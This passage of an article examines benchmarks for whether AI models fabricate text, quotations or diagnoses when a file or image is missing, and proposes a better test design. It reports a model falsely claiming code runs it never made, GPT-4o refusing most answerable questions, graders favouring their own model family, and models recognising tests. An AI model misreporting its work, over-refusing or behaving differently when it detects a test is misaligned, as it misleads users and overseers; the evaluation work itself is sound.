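| Claude Mythos Preview | 94% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 92% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 87% |

With 500 prompts, chance can easily move a score by two or three points, so the first three models are nearly tied on missing text. Mythos 5 is clearly behind them, although it gave more right answers than any earlier Claude model on three of four tests of factual recall. Anthropic suggests that both results occur because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer. This helps when the model knows the answer but hurts when the file is missing, so a more capable model can be worse at noticing that a file is missing.

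Anthropic picked prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate, so these scores don't show how often the models fabricate in ordinary use. They also don't show how often the models ask for the missing piece, which Anthropic describes as the honest response. The published figure is the share of replies without fabrication, so a reply that only says "I can't see an attachment" would presumably pass.

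Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Opus 5 (July) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) don't report this test. Instead, a broad automated audit scores "input hallucination", which covers misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models across about 4,100 simulated investigations. But the scores depend on the mix of scenarios, so they can't be converted into a rate for missing documents.

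The problem still occurs. In one of Anthropic's examples, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tool for running code and so had done no runs.

Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes a test that is closer to an exact-wording request. The user asks for the exact command for a program that was not in the model's training data, and the model has no tools to look it up. The model should say that it doesn't know. Opus 4.8 did so almost every time, a more than tenfold improvement over Opus 4.7. The July version of the test provides documentation and a faulty command from a colleague, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 nearly always consulted the documentation before running anything.

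So the best models can avoid guessing exact text when the subject is completely unfamiliar. But the May test gives credit for admitting ignorance, and apparently no extra credit for asking the user to paste in the manual.

### Missing images and damaged documents

Siddharth Vohra, a student at Carnegie Mellon University, tested what models do when a medical image is missing. According to *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), Vohra asked Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini about chest X-rays, brain scans and skin pictures for 12 simulated patients, without attaching any image. In about 82 percent of nearly 11,700 replies, the models declined because there was no image. In the other 18 percent, they invented a diagnosis that reflected the patient's age, gender and race. For example, GPT-5 named sarcoidosis, a rare inflammatory disease, for about 77 percent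 of young Black patients in the chest X-ray questions.

Details in the prompt can change what a model invents. A test about contracts should vary the type of business and the country, in case some combinations lead the model to invent details more often than others. Vohra's figures don't separate the replies that asked for the image from those that only declined.

*RefusalBench* starts with questions that models can answer from supplied documents, then damages the question or the documents in one of six ways, such as removing a necessary fact. The model must either answer or give a refusal code, and a refusal is correct only if the code matches the damage. No code covers asking the user, so a model can't get credit for requesting the source.

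Requiring the right code is still useful, because a model that mistakes a missing clause for an ambiguous question would ask the user for the wrong thing. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal accuracy with a single document, at 73 percent, but its accuracy was only 36 percent with several. Newer models may well do better.

The table compares the four tests.

| Test | What is missing | What counts as success | Is asking worth more than a bare refusal? |
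|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, missing context | A file, a template entry or an earlier conversation | No fabrication | Apparently not |
| Anthropic, exact command | Any knowledge of the program | Admitting ignorance | Apparently not |
| Sapio, missing image | A medical image | No invented diagnosis | Not in the published figures |
| *RefusalBench* | A necessary fact, among other defects | The matching refusal code | No, because asking is not an option |

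### Why good scores do not settle the matter

A model can detect a missing attachment by checking its context, but that check won't show whether it remembers a statute correctly. It could therefore score 94 percent on a test of missing attachments and still confidently recite a section that the legislature changed last year.

Recitation tests measure memory, but they discourage asking for the source document. GPBam prohibited questions to the user, and CLaw used overlap scores, which give a refusal less credit than a plausible made-up answer.

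A test can also reward too much caution. In *RefusalBench*, GPT-4o refused in all but 4.3 percent of the single-document cases that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it could have answered. This second problem showed up because the benchmark includes mildly damaged questions that a competent model should still answer. The published missing-context scores have no matching set of prompts with the file attached, so they can't show whether a model asks for documents it already has.

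### A fuller test

A better test would vary two things independently: whether the user needs the exact wording, and whether the assistant can read the text.

| | Text missing | Text in the context |
|---|---|---|
| **User needs the exact wording** | Ask for the document, or recite a passage the model reliably knows | Quote the passage exactly |
| **User needs the gist** | Explain without asking | Explain from the text |

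The tester should ask each question twice, once with the file and once without, so that any difference in the replies comes from the file. The questions can vary in the user's purpose, such as "Quote section 12 for my letter" and "What is section 12 for?" Some should depend on the document's wording without mentioning it, such as a tenant's question about whether an email was good enough.

The test also needs several kinds of provision, because an assistant may handle one kind well and another badly.

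| Provision | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Common | The First Amendment | Whether the assistant asks for a text it could recite |
| Obscure | A rarely quoted section of a tax law | Whether it recognizes that its memory is patchy |
| Amended | A section changed after the model's training data ended | Whether it allows for changes it can't know about |
| Invented | Clause 14.2 of a contract written for the test | Whether it fabricates text it has never seen |

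Questions about invented provisions are the easiest to score because, without the file, almost any wording the assistant gives is fabricated. But an assistant can easily tell that it doesn't have a private contract, so some invented provisions should look public, such as a section number just past the end of a real statute.

For amended provisions, the tester has to know when the model's training data ended. Anthropic gives May 2026 for Opus 5 and June 2026 for Fable 5.1, so a statute that changed in autumn 2026 would work for both. The tester should run these prompts both with and without web search. With search on, a request to paste in the statute usually counts as needless.

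Two levels of need, two levels of availability and four kinds of provision make 16 combinations. With 50 prompts for each, the test would have 800 prompts, fewer than the 1,000 in Anthropic's two sets.

The test should continue after the assistant asks for the document. In a second turn, the tester supplies it and checks the assistant's quotation against it. In some conversations, the tester should instead supply last year's draft or a clause missing its last sentence, or say that the user has no copy. The assistant should notice the draft's date or the visible gap in the clause, and give the gist from memory if the user has no copy.

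### What to count

Four rates cover most of what matters:

- **Exact-text rate:** the share of exact-wording requests that the assistant answers with the complete passage, correct to the character.
- **Fabrication rate:** the share of exact-wording requests for which it fabricates the wording.
- **Source-request rate:** the share of exact-wording requests without the text in which it asks for the document or passage.
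- **Needless-request rate:** the share of prompts in which it asks although the text is in the context or the gist would do.

The tester should report the first two separately for prompts with and without the source text. Outdated wording counts as fabrication if the assistant presents it as current, but it needs a separate count because search can fix it. Bare refusals and answers that give only the gist also need separate counts, so that they aren't mixed in with requests for the source.

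### Two assistants compared

Suppose a tester gives two invented assistants 200 exact-wording requests, 100 without the text and 100 with it.

| Reply | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Text missing: asks for it | 70 | 30 |
| Text missing: gives altered text | 20 | 45 |
| Text missing: gives the exact text | 10 | 25 |
| Text present: asks needlessly | 15 | 2 |
| Text present: gives the exact text | 85 | 98 |

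An exact quotation earns 1 point, a justified request earns 0.6, a needless request loses 0.2, and an altered quotation loses L. The totals are:

A: 70 × 0.6 + 10 + 85 − 15 × 0.2 − 20L = 134 − 20L

B: 30 × 0.6 + 25 + 98 − 2 × 0.2 − 45L = 140.6 − 45L

A leads when 25L is greater than 6.6, or when L exceeds about 0.26. Even for a curious user with L = 0.5, A would win by 124 to 118.1. If errors were harmless (L = 0), B would win because it makes fewer needless requests.

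This result depends on half the requests lacking the text. If only one in ten did, the scores per 100 requests would be 79 − 2L for A and about 92.1 − 4.5L for B, and A would lead only when L exceeded about 5.3. No published figure seems to exist for how often users ask about documents they haven't supplied, but a developer could estimate it from its own product's conversations.

A's lower fabrication rate doesn't mean it is better at judging when its memory is reliable. When the text was missing, A recited 30 passages and got 33 percent right, while B recited 70 and got 36 percent right. If B had asked for the source in 40 of those 70 cases, chosen at random, it would have given about 11 exact and 19 altered passages, almost the same as A. An assistant with good judgment would still recite the First Amendment but ask for the text of an obscure tax law, so the tester should compare the two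 assistants' rates separately for each kind of provision.

The fixed 0.6 points for a request stands in for the result of the second turn. Suppose the tester supplies the text after each of A's 70 requests, and A quotes 66 passages exactly and alters four. If each exact quotation earns 1 point, each altered one loses L points, and each request loses 0.2, A earns 52 − 4L points from these conversations instead of 42. The total is 50 for the curious user but 12 for a court filing, where L = 10. Scoring the final quotation is therefore better than giving a fixed credit, which would be 42 points in both cases.

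The penalty for wrong answers can change which model scores higher, as with o4-mini and GPT-5 mini. In a test of factual recall, Anthropic found that Opus 5's accuracy was 11 percent higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of wrong answers was 6 percent higher. If those are percentage points, Opus 4.8 scores higher once a wrong answer loses more than about 1.8 points. Publishing both rates separately lets a law firm and a trivia app each choose their own penalty.

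### When the grader is wrong

A program can check whether a quotation is exact if the answer key contains the right version of the text. Deciding whether a reply asks for the document is harder. "I don't have that contract" may be a polite way of asking for it or just a refusal, and two graders could reasonably disagree.

Such disagreements can change the result. Suppose 14 of the 70 responses counted as A's source requests were bare refusals, which score zero. A would lose 8.4 points, and L would have to exceed 0.6 instead of 0.26 for A to lead. The tester needs a written rule, for example that a source request must name the missing text and invite the user to supply it.

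Models that act as graders also apply different standards. *RefusalBench* had models check one another's test questions as well as their own. On average, they approved 91 percent of their own questions and 82 percent of other models' questions. Agreement between some pairs of models was barely better than chance. *RefusalBench* kept only questions that every model approved, but a human expert still rejected about 7 percent of a sample from the single-document test and 12 percent from the multi-document one.

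A grader may also favour replies from its own family of models. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 grade transcripts of bad behaviour and told it either that Claude had produced them or that another model had. It graded more leniently when told the transcripts were Claude's, but only by about 0.1 points out of 10. Anthropic found no measurable bias in Opus 4.8. Unclear rules about what counts as a source request probably matter more than a bias this small, but having people label a sample of the replies would help detect both problems.

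### When the model can tell that it is a test

A model that recognizes a test may be more careful than it is with real users. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Opus 5 for this recognition before its release. In the results, which Anthropic reproduces, Opus 5 distinguished real usage data from synthetic copies shown alongside it 95 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for Opus 4.7. Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8 percent of runs of one evaluation, so not mentioning a test is weak evidence that a model hasn't noticed it.

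Those evaluations were about sabotage of AI safety research, and nobody seems to have measured the effect on source requests. It could be large for crude prompts, such as "Summarize the attached contract" with no contract or other context. Such a prompt looks artificial, whereas real users forget attachments in the middle of long conversations about something else. Testers can make prompts more realistic by removing a file from real conversations, with the users' permission.

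A developer can also check the assistant in ordinary use. Software could flag replies that quote a numbered clause when no document in the context contains those words. Some flagged replies would quote public texts correctly, so a person would have to check a sample. If the assistant fabricates much more often in real use than in the test, the test prompts are probably too easy or too recognizable.

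### When the questions leak

Once a test is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models. A model might then learn to ask for the document on those prompts without becoming more careful in general. If an invented contract leaks, a model could recite clause 14.2 correctly with no file attached, and the tester would see an exact quotation instead of the expected request.

*RefusalBench* includes a mathematical argument for replacing the questions regularly. Let n be the number of questions in a fixed test, ε the largest error in the score that the tester will tolerate, and Δ the amount by which leaks and other changes have shifted the true score since the test was written. As long as Δ is smaller than ε, the chance of a larger error is at most:

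2 × exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

For 500 questions and a tolerance of 10 percentage points, this limit is below one in 10,000 with no shift and about 16 percent with a shift of 5 points. With a shift of 10 points, the formula provides no guarantee, however many questions the test has. New questions avoid this problem because they measure current behaviour directly.

A program can easily replace invented contracts by changing the parties, numbers and exceptions before each round of testing. Statutes are harder to replace, but legislatures pass new amendments every year. Testers can also keep most questions private and publish only the method and a few examples. If a model does much better on the published examples than on new questions of the same kind, the examples probably leaked into its training data.
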